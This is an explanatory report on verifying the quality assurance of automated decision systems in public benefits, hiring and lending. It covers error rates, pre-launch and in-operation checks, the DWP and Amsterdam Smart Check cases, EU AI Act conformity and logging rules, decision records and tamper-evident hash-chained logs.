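# Verifying the quality assurance of automated decision systems in operation

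## What an automated decision system is and what its quality assurance must show

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that someone else uses to make one. Public bodies use them to assess benefit claims and visa applications and to choose cases for fraud checks. Companies use them to approve loans, price insurance and sort job applicants. Quality assurance is the set of planned checks that give grounds for believing that a system meets its requirements and that its risks are under control. Some checks come before launch, and others continue for as long as the system handles real cases. The organisation that develops or supplies a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. A government department that builds and uses its own system is both its provider and its deployer.

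The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets rules for Canadian federal departments, covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. As of April 2024, its quality assurance duties went well beyond software testing. Departments had to test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule afterwards, validate data, consult outside experts, train staff and allow for human intervention.

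*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a similar definition, which includes any automated process whose output a human relies on, even in part. It contrasts this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which reserves its higher standards for significant decisions that software makes alone.

How widely an automated decision system is defined affects which questions get answered. In October 2026, a British MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most UK benefits, how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share the department had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the figures. Yet DWP's *Universal Credit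 Advances Model*, a record published in December 2025, describes a machine-learning model that scores requests for an advance on a first benefit payment and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The two statements are compatible, since an employee's check before payment need not count as a fraud investigation. But the model is an automated decision system on the wide definition, and the MP's questions are worth asking about it.

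### From fixed rules to drafted decisions

The simplest systems apply rules that people wrote. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that merely applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, but includes rules that people derived from their own experience and discretion. Simple rules can still be unsafe, though this may be a sensible way to decide which departments must meet the directive's administrative requirements. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the Australian "robodebt" case, in which the federal government from 2015 matched tax records against welfare records to find overpayments. The matching assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, which is often false for anyone with irregular work. Staff had previously reviewed a subset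 of the mismatches and gathered more evidence. Under the new system, a mismatch triggered a letter, and if the recipient did not respond, the government raised a debt. It later agreed to repay more than A$750 million, pay compensation and cancel over A$1.7 billion in outstanding debts.

Other systems learn their rules from data. In a loan example from Caetano and colleagues, developers train a model on the transaction histories of customers who did and did not repay. The model takes a new applicant's history and outputs a probability of repayment. The bank then needs a further rule to turn that probability, along with any other considerations, into a yes or a no. The model and this rule need separate checks because a poor rule can produce bad decisions even when the probabilities are accurate.

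Somebody also has to choose what the model learns to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a company that wants software to find "good" employees. If the company defines "good" as rarely late, the model may mark down people who live far from work. If immigrants are poorer on average and live further out, the model will mark them down too, however well they do the job. Such a model could predict lateness very accurately and still fail to identify good employees.

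Language models that summarise files or draft decisions are the newest kind of automated decision system. The Canadian guide explicitly covers generative AI. Its examples include a summary of a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. Neither has to produce a score. A summary that omits a medical certificate can change the outcome even if it doesn't recommend refusal, so the deployer has to define what counts as an error before it can measure how often errors occur.

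### The parts around the software

Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose it is used for, the assumptions behind it, or the organisation around it. They treat automated decision-making as a process that runs from procurement to the consequences of decisions and any later investigation.

The DWP advances model illustrates the parts of a working system. It takes claim data when a claimant applies and estimates the probability of fraud. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the system flags claimants whose score is above a set level, the decision threshold. An employee then reviews all the relevant information for each flagged request, without being told the score or that a model made the referral. The same queue contains a control group of randomly selected requests. Claimants can appeal a refusal by the ordinary route.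 DWP retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds disparities.

Any of these parts can fail even when the model hasn't changed. For instance, a data feed can go stale, or a low threshold can send staff more cases than they have time to read.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a month, and a model flags 500 of them for investigation. Before launch, the agency tested the model on 20,000 past claims. A separate team had already worked out from the evidence which of those claims were incorrect, without seeing the model's output. Answers that people establish independently of the system are called the ground truth.

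On the past claims, 40% of the claims the model flagged were incorrect (its precision), and it flagged 60% of all the incorrect claims (its recall). If both figures hold in operation, 200 of the 500 monthly flags are right and 300 are wrong. The 200 correct flags are 60% of all the incorrect claims, so there are about 333 incorrect claims a month, and the model misses about 133 of them.

| | Claim is incorrect | Claim is correct | Total |
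|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 300 (false positives) | 500 |
| Not flagged | 133 (false negatives) | 9,367 | 9,500 |
| Total | 333 | 9,667 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but missed. A false positive can cost an entitled claimant their income, while a false negative costs taxpayers money.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 9,567 of 10,000 claims correctly, or 95.7%. Because incorrect claims are rare, a program that never flagged anybody would get 9,667 right, but it would find none of the incorrect claims.

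A comparison with chance can also make a system look better than it is. If the agency picked 500 claims at random, it would find about 17 incorrect ones. The model finds twelve times as many, but three in five of the people it flags still have a correct claim. DWP reports that its advances model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. That ratio does not show how many flags are wrong. In the example, a model three times better than chance would have a precision of 10%, and 450 of its 500 flags would be wrong.

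The agency can trade one error for the other by moving the decision threshold. Suppose it lowered the threshold until the model flagged 1,000 claims a month and caught 250 of the 333 incorrect ones. Recall would rise to 75% and precision would fall to 25%, with 750 wrong flags instead of 300. Which setting is better can't be calculated, because it depends on how bad a wrong flag is for the person who gets one, and that depends on what happens after the flag.

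These figures are only as good as the ground truth, which is hard to get in live operation. DWP's fairness assessment of July 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), treats a referral as correct if an employee then refused payment. Hiding the score from employees makes this a better test, since they cannot simply defer to the model. But if an employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the refusal still counts as a success for the model. DWP also told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the model had identified around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years which staff rejected on review. This figure also counts refusals, so it does not show how many of the requests were fraudulent.

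The agency's monthly numbers are also a projection from old claims. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how the inputs relate to the right answer, that makes earlier test results unreliable. For example, more students might start to claim benefits, or a pattern that used to indicate an error might become normal after the benefit rules change.

Another DWP system, which flagged housing benefit claims, performed much worse in live use than in its pilot, according to published figures. In the pilot, two-thirds of the high-risk cases that staff reviewed involved the wrong amount of benefit, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), a summary by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The Guardian reported that over three years of live use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, and officials had spent about £4.4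 million on checks that saved no money. Drift could explain the fall, but so could differences between the pilot cases and later ones, and the two percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What it takes to verify a risk mitigation

A risk mitigation is a measure meant to make a known harm less likely or less severe. At the benefits agency, an official must review each flag before payment stops. To verify this mitigation, the agency needs an indicator, meaning a quantity it measures regularly, with a threshold that triggers a stated action. This threshold is the agency's alarm level and is separate from the decision threshold that the model's scores have to pass. The full chain might look like this, with an illustrative alarm level.

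| Link | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Risk | A person entitled to benefit loses it because of a wrong flag |
| Measure | An official reviews each flag before payment stops |
| Indicator | Share of stopped payments that prove wrong when a second official, who sees neither the flag nor the first decision, decides a random sample afresh |
| Threshold | More than 5% of the sample |
| Evidence kept | The claim data, score, software version, reviewer, time, decision and reasons for each flag, plus the second official's findings |
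| Action | The agency suspends stops that began with a flag, restores wrongly stopped payments and finds the cause before it resumes |

Real documentation often has some links and lacks others. DWP has committed to retrain the model after a "significant" drop in performance, but the published record gives no figure for "significant". The fairness assessment is more exact about measurement. It compares how often the model flags different groups and how often staff then refuse payment, and describes any ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as "notable", but it leaves the response to judgement. In 2025 the model was flagging some age groups and non-UK nationals more often without a matching rise in refusals, and DWP decided to retrain it and keep it running in the meantime.

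Quality assurance needs separate evidence that a procedure exists, that it is followed, and that it has the intended effect. Auditors have long used a similar division. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, illustrates it with cost estimates. An agency may have no documented process for making them, it may have one but never communicate it to the offices concerned, or those offices may know the policy but lack the trained staff to carry it out. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the current rulebook for federal agencies, also refers to designing, implementing and operating controls.

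For the benefits agency, a written instruction proves that the procedure exists, and records showing a review before every stopped payment prove that officials follow it. Neither proves that fewer entitled people lose money. Officials could comply perfectly by opening all 500 files on time, yet confirm every flag, and 300 people with correct claims would still lose their payments. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people may "rubber stamp" what the computer has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise.

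Counting how many flags the officials reject would not be enough either, because the count doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones. Since 300 of the 500 flags are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject 60%. Officials who rejected 300 flags at random would also reject 60%, but on average they would clear only 180 of the people with correct claims and leave the other 120 without their money. This is why the indicator in the table relies on a fresh decision in individual cases.

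Medical device makers work under a stricter version of the same idea. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains that the international standard for risk management in that industry requires manufacturers to verify that a safety measure is in place, and then that it is effective. They must also re-estimate the remaining risk and check that the measure has not introduced new risks.

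Suppose the agency did this and found that officials clear 240 of the 300 wrong flags, but also mistakenly clear 20 of the 200 right ones. The review has cut wrongly stopped payments from 300 a month to 60. Despite this large reduction, the error rate is still far over the alarm level, because officials wrongly stop 60 of the 240 payments they stop, or 25%. The review also lets through 20 incorrect claims, on top of the 133 that the model missed. It cannot catch those 133 because no official sees them. To catch more of them, the agency would have to improve the model or lower the decision threshold, and a lower threshold would send the same officials more wrong flags to clear.

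## How checks before launch differ from checks in operation

The benefits agency's 40% precision came from a test on past claims. Before a system handles a real case, an organisation can also assess how much harm the system might do, ask outside experts to review it, and document that it meets legal requirements. All these checks depend on predictions about how the system will behave in use, because nobody has yet seen it make live decisions.

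### The checks before launch

Canadian federal departments start with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that each department fills in about its own project. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the weighted questions cover matters such as the system's design, data, type of decision and impact. The score puts the project at a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact), which determines how strict the other requirements are. An impact assessment can show that a department has considered whom the system might harm, and it directs scrutiny to the riskier projects, but it can't show how often the system will be wrong. A department that underrates its project's impact also gets lighter requirements.

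Validation on held-out data measures errors. Developers train the model on one set of past cases and test it on another. Without this separation, a model that had memorised its training cases would score well. The test measures how well the model reproduces the recorded answers in cases like those it was trained on. If those answers came from caseworkers who were harder on one group, the held-out cases contain the same bias, and a model that copies it will score well.

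Canada requires peer review for projects at levels 2 to 4. The department must consult at least one expert at levels 2 and 3, and at level 4 it needs at least two experts and two independent reports. Reviewers can come from government, universities, civil society groups or vendors, and they normally need five years' relevant experience. They must disclose conflicts of interest, such as earlier work on the system, but the department still chooses them and may pay them.

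Reviewers see the impact assessment and its supporting documents. The government's suggested list includes source code, performance figures, evidence of bias testing and staff instructions. Reviewers should also have access to the model "where possible". They check that the impact level is right, which partly makes up for the department scoring itself. But they don't have to reproduce the department's results, so a favourable review may still be based on the department's own figures.

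The department must publish the full review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. The government encourages, but doesn't require, the department to publish its response as well, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The report should state which version of the model the experts reviewed, so that a reader can later check whether the department still uses that version.

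The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers use in hiring. *Article 3* of the Act defines this assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the high-risk requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that these requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

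Conformity assessment often involves no outside inspection. In seven of the Act's eight areas of high-risk use, providers assess their own systems, according to *Article 43*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to carry out assessments. AI in regulated products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure for that product.

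According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the high-risk duties will not become compulsory until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A completed self-assessment will then show that the provider has set out a case for the system's compliance, but not that anyone independent has tested that case.

### Why the results may not hold in use

Suppose the benefits agency introduces a clearer claim form, and the number of incorrect claims halves, from about 333 a month to 167. The model still catches 60% of the incorrect claims and wrongly flags 3.1% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 100 incorrect claims and about 305 correct ones. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are incorrect, falls from 40% in the test to 25%, even though the new form was an improvement and nobody made a mistake.

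Data feeds can change too, sometimes because of an improvement elsewhere. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. The ratings the second system receives now mean something different from those it was tested with, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

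Tests of a model usually leave out the staff who use it, but the outcome for a claimant depends on both. Officials may check the first few hundred flags carefully and then begin to trust them. They may also learn which entries on a form trigger a flag and fill it in differently. A pilot can reveal some of this, although people may behave differently when they know they are in one.

Decisions also shape the data that the agency collects later. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each have 30 incorrect claims. If the agency checks 300 randomly chosen claims from the first group and 100 from the second, it will find about nine errors in the first and three in the second. If it then retrains the model on these results, treating every unchecked claim as correct, the first group will look three times as error-prone, and the new model will flag its claims more often. Amnesty International's *Dutch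 childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop" in the Dutch childcare benefits system, where an algorithm that adapted with experience flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones.

Sometimes the deployer doesn't know its system has changed. If a hiring tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, and that company replaces the model with a newer version, the employer's old test results describe software it no longer uses.

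Even unchanged software can give different results. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that AI outputs typically vary for the same input. Suppose a language model summarises a claimant's file and leaves out a medical certificate in one run out of 20. A test that runs the file once before launch will miss the fault 95% of the time. If the system then summarises 1,000 such files in operation, about 50 summaries will lack the certificate.

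| | Before launch | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is the system good enough to start using? | Does it still work, with these cases and these staff? |
| Data available | Past cases, often with recorded answers, and design documents | Current cases and decisions, often without an independent answer |
| Who checks | Developers, the provider, expert reviewers and sometimes a notified body | The deployer and provider, and sometimes auditors or regulators |
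| What failure looks like | A poor test result or a reviewer's objection, which can delay the launch | Wrong decisions about real people, which may go unnoticed for months |

The difference in data is the hardest to overcome. Before launch, the agency can work out the right answer for every test case, but the cases are old. In operation, it has current cases, but if it investigates only flagged claims, it learns little about those the model should have flagged but didn't.

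### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran most of these checks on a welfare model called Smart Check, but got different results in live use. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model's code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the analysis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by MIT Technology Review and its partners, covers the history.

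The city began designing the model in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, but they found no wrongdoing in more than half of their investigations. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and used a type of model whose predictions people can trace to the inputs. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging only around 7% of beneficiaries.

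The city also carried out data protection and human rights assessments and consulted the firm Deloitte. A 15-member council that included benefit recipients persuaded the city to drop some variables, but then opposed the whole experiment. In March 2022 the council wrote that the algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This is a stronger test than ordinary held-out validation, because the applications were recent and the experts examined them afresh.

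The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse's figures, the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so Dutch applicants fared worse on that measure. The city also tested its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

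To correct the model, developers changed the weight of each training case. Among cases worth investigating, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the reverse among other cases. In a new test, the gap in wrong flags by nationality almost disappeared. In internal testing, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tested for.

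The live pilot ran in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse, or from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public entry on the model. It covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It mostly led to more investigations, and the share that found a problem hardly changed.

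Lighthouse convincingly attributes the extra investigations to the model's training data. Most cases in that data were worth investigating, so the model's threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. It ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' errors, so the mix of applicants may have contributed, and so may chance. For example, if half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, that would be about 80 men and 98 women, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

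It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which ruled out a direct comparison. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications. The city's entry describes an employee checking the model's label afterwards. This may be the review the Pulitzer Center means, but it isn't an independent comparison. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam calls the pilot's results positive on the chosen metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

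Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Some of the team had wanted about 12 more months to refine it. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, whose bias it had also measured. The city's public entry for the model, last updated in September 2025, lists it as out of use. The entry still includes the pre-launch conclusions that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and is better at selecting applications, but it doesn't include the pilot results.

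Amsterdam's early tests were worth doing because they revealed the first bias before it affected any applicants. But they couldn't establish that the corrected model would stay fair, and the city learned this only by using the model on real people.

### What practitioners find hard to monitor

Amsterdam knew it wanted to monitor its pilot for bias and effectiveness, but many organisations are less sure what to monitor. Rao and colleagues wrote NIST AI 800-4 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the report in March 2026. They started with 23 papers and expanded the set to 87 by following up citations and suggestions from participants in three workshops they held in 2025. The participants included staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers then sorted the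 participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted extracts from the papers in the same way.

The result was six categories of monitoring. The examples below apply them to the benefits agency.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | This month's precision and recall |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Outages and missing data |
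| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Whether officials understand the reasons for a flag |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to work out how to avoid a flag |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Whether claimants receive required notices |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Whether entitled people stop claiming |

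The most basic gap is a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods. Participants were often unsure what to measure or what to do after detecting an anomaly, so both the indicator and the action in the benefits agency's chain from risk to action may be missing. Deployers have little direct view into the models they use, and organisations share too little about incidents. Rao and colleagues also list practical barriers, including cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and the risk that monitoring exposes private information. Problems in particular categories include detecting drift and capturing feedback between people and AI.

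Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. That is plausible, but a count of remarks measures what these participants wanted to discuss, which isn't necessarily what causes the most harm. The report concentrates on generative AI, so not every difficulty in it applies to a simple scoring model. Rao and colleagues did not test which monitoring methods work, so the report is best read as a catalogue of problems.

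### When a change requires the checks again

No organisation can repeat every pre-launch check after every small update, so it needs a rule for when a change is large enough to require new checks. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same deployer continues to use the system. Schnurr explains that this is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

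Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, adds their attendance and performance records, and has it analyse videos of candidates. Together, these changes would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether smaller changes would count, for example if the retailer retrained the model on the past year's applications or lowered the cut-off for its shortlist, or if the supplier replaced the underlying model.

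Changing a cut-off involves no new code or data, but lowering the benefits agency's cut-off more than doubled its wrong flags.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. This sounds broader than the definition itself. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the question. Schnurr suggests including criteria, such as whether a change significantly affects performance or bias, and lists of changes that do and don't count. Schnurr wrote the paper for the research centre CERRE, with support or input from organisations including CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Such companies have a stake in which changes count.

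Planned changes can be exempt from a new check, so providers have a reason to define the first assessment broadly. This is reasonable if they test the changes they plan for. Otherwise, a vague plan could allow a large change without a new check.

A deployer or other third party that makes a substantial modification becomes the system's provider and must assess it, which would be difficult without the original provider's help. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, the original provider must supply the necessary documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing where relevant. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr cites EU guidance on product rules under which providers don't have to repeat tests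 on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

The rule applies to changes in the system, but much of what can invalidate a test happens outside the system. The agency's new claim form cut the model's precision from 40% to 25% without any change to the model, so the new form would not by itself count as a substantial modification. The agency would discover the drop only if it kept measuring precision after launch.

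## Decision records and logs

To keep measuring precision, the benefits agency has to know which claims the model flagged and how each one ended, often months later. A decision record stores the facts needed to reconstruct one decision: the inputs, the software version, the output, what staff did and the result. A log is a list of events that software records as they happen.

A decision record usually draws on several logs, plus facts that only a person can supply. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive record-keeping, where software stores events automatically, from active record-keeping, where a person has to enter the information. An official's reasons for a decision need active record-keeping, so they are easier to lose than a score.

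### One flagged claim

Suppose a shop worker claims a benefit and declares earnings of €640 a month. The model flags the claim, an official stops the payment, and the claimant appeals. The table gives the full record, and its last column shows, for each field, what an outsider could not answer if the agency had not stored it.

| Field | Entry | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | Claim 20417 | Which entries in the various logs belong together? |
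| Inputs as received | 3 March, 09:14: declared earnings €640, payroll earnings €1,280 | What information did the model use? |
| Data source | Claim form; tax authority's payroll file, batch 118 | Where did a wrong figure come from, and which other claims did it affect? |
| Software version | Risk model 4.2 | Do the agency's test results apply to the model that scored this claim? |
| Decision threshold | 0.60, in force since 12 January | Should this score have led to a flag? |
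| Output | Score 0.71, flagged | Did the model prompt the check, or did an official? |
| Explanation given | "Payroll earnings exceed declared earnings", shown to the official | What did the official know about the reason for the flag? |
| Reviewer's action | 5 March: official 36 opened the file at 14:02 and stopped payment at 14:06 | Did a person review the claim before payment stopped? |
| Reviewer's reasons | "Undeclared earnings. Payroll figure accepted." | What evidence did the official rely on? |
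| Notice sent | 6 March: letter giving the reason and the appeal deadline | Could the claimant have known what to contest, and by when? |
| Appeal | 20 March: claimant sent payslips showing €640 | Did anyone challenge the decision, and with what evidence? |
| Final result | 17 April: payroll file had counted each payment twice; agency restored the benefit and paid arrears | Was the flag right? |

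If the record has all the fields, an outsider can trace the mistake to a wrong number in the payroll file. The model used that number, and the official accepted it without asking for payslips.

The record has to contain the inputs as the model received them. If the tax authority corrected its file on 10 March, an agency that had stored only a link to the payroll database would find €640 there in April, and the flag would look like a fault in the model. The batch number is even more useful, because the agency can use it to find every other claim it scored with batch 118, including those of people who never appealed.

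The record should also include the threshold in force at the time of the decision. If the agency raised the threshold to 0.75 on 9 March, anyone who checked an earlier claim scoring 0.71 against the current setting would wrongly conclude that the model should not have flagged it.

An auditor can check the stored score by running model 4.2 again on the stored inputs, provided the agency kept a copy of the old model. This usually won't work for a language model's summary, because its output varies from run to run, so the agency has to store the text the official read.

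The final result is easy to misread. If the claimant had not appealed, the last entry would have been a stopped payment, the same entry a correct flag would have produced. The record should therefore show whether someone established the result from evidence or it stood because nobody contested it.

The agency also needs records for the 9,500 claims a month that the model doesn't flag. These can be shorter, but without at least the inputs, model version and score, the agency can't investigate what the model missed or work out which claims a different threshold would have caught.

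### Records of the whole process

Even a complete record of claim 20417 doesn't show why the agency trusted payroll data or whether anyone had tested the feed for duplicate payments. Cobbe and colleagues propose "reviewability" to cover such questions, which means keeping records that let someone assess both individual decisions and the process that produced them. They divide that process into four stages.

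Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing the impact and procuring the model. The agency would record why it wanted the model, how the process it replaced worked, and which tests the supplier had to pass. Model building covers collecting and preparing data, then training and testing the model. Useful records here include how developers filled in missing values and how they defined fairness, since two reasonable definitions can conflict.

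The decision-making stage covers deployment, use and consequences. This stage includes claim 20417's record, along with staff manuals and training. The last stage, investigation, covers audits and disclosures. The agency would record who examined the system, what they found, what the agency changed as a result, and which records it released to whom.

The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Judges generally ask whether a decision-maker followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was the best one. For example, a decision-maker must consider all relevant information, ignore irrelevant information, and not rely on information that is factually wrong. They can take advice but can't delegate the whole decision. A reviewer could apply these tests to claim 20417 without understanding how the model calculates a score, because the record is enough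 to establish that the official relied on a false earnings figure.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording only information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will hold the organisation to account. A claimant might need the two earnings figures and their sources, while an auditor would also need version numbers and test results. Too much material can hide the important parts, but incomplete records can also mislead. If the agency logged its model in detail and its payroll feed hardly at all, investigators would tend to find faults in the model.

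They also insist that organisations record what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the manual.

Reviewability is a method for deciding what to record, and the paper doesn't test it on a working system. Reviewability's legal origins also limit what it can establish. An agency could follow a lawful process, document every stage and still wrongly stop 60 payments a month.

### Tamper-evident logs

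Outsiders also need some assurance that nobody has altered the records. An agency facing a lawsuit has a motive to change its files in its favor, and its administrators usually have the access to do so. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short string of characters called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even the slightest change gives a different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. The log uses these hashes to chain its entries together. The hashes below are shortened for illustration.

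1. The software writes the first entry, "model 4.2 scored claim 20417 at 0.71", and calculates its hash, 9a3e.
2. The second entry contains the next event, "official 36 stopped payment", and the previous hash, 9a3e. The software hashes both together and gets 41d7.
3. The third entry contains "letter sent" and 41d7. Its hash is c802.
4. An auditor later recalculates every hash from the first entry onwards and compares the results with the stored ones.

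The hash of entry *n* is *hₙ* = H(*eₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*), where *eₙ* is the new event, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes the score in the first entry to 0.51, that entry's hash is no longer 9a3e, but the second entry still contains 9a3e, so the auditor sees the mismatch.

Someone with full control of the log could get round this by recalculating all the later hashes too, which a computer can do quickly. The agency therefore has to give its latest hash to an outsider regularly. If an auditor already holds c802, a rewritten chain will end in a different hash and the auditor will notice. Entries made since the last handover can still be changed without detection, so daily handovers give better protection than monthly ones.

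To correct an honest mistake, the agency adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place.

Cobbe and colleagues call for ways to verify both the integrity and the veracity of records. A hash chain helps only with integrity. The payroll figure of €1,280 was already false when it reached the agency, and the chain would have preserved it unchanged. It would also preserve an official's entry of "bank statements checked" even if the official had never opened them.

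The chain also does not reveal an event that the software never logged. The agency can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a separate system. If its payment ledger shows 240 stopped payments in a month and the log contains only 231 decisions to stop payment, nine are missing. To test whether entries are true, someone has to compare a sample with original evidence, such as payslips.

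### What the law requires organisations to keep

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on creating logs and on keeping them. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after launch, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

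Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for the logs of certain systems that identify people from biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. None of Article 12's three purposes for logging is to reconstruct a decision for the person it affected, so a log could plausibly satisfy the article and still lack the official's reasons or the letter to the claimant.

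*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In claim 20417, an automatic log would show that official 36 pressed "stop payment", but not whether a manager had told staff to accept payroll figures without question. The paper makes a convincing case that investigators need more than such logs, but it's less clear that Article 12 requires more.

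The retention periods below come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, and from published accounts of California's employment regulations.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical and quality management documents, declaration of conformity, and any decisions by notified bodies | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
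| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| California employment regulations | Employer or other covered organisation | Applications, personnel records, selection criteria and data from automated decision systems | Four years |

The two six-month periods are minimums. Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep theirs under financial services rules. A benefits agency whose appeals can last a year has good reason to keep logs for more than a year, but the Act sets no figure beyond the six-month minimum.

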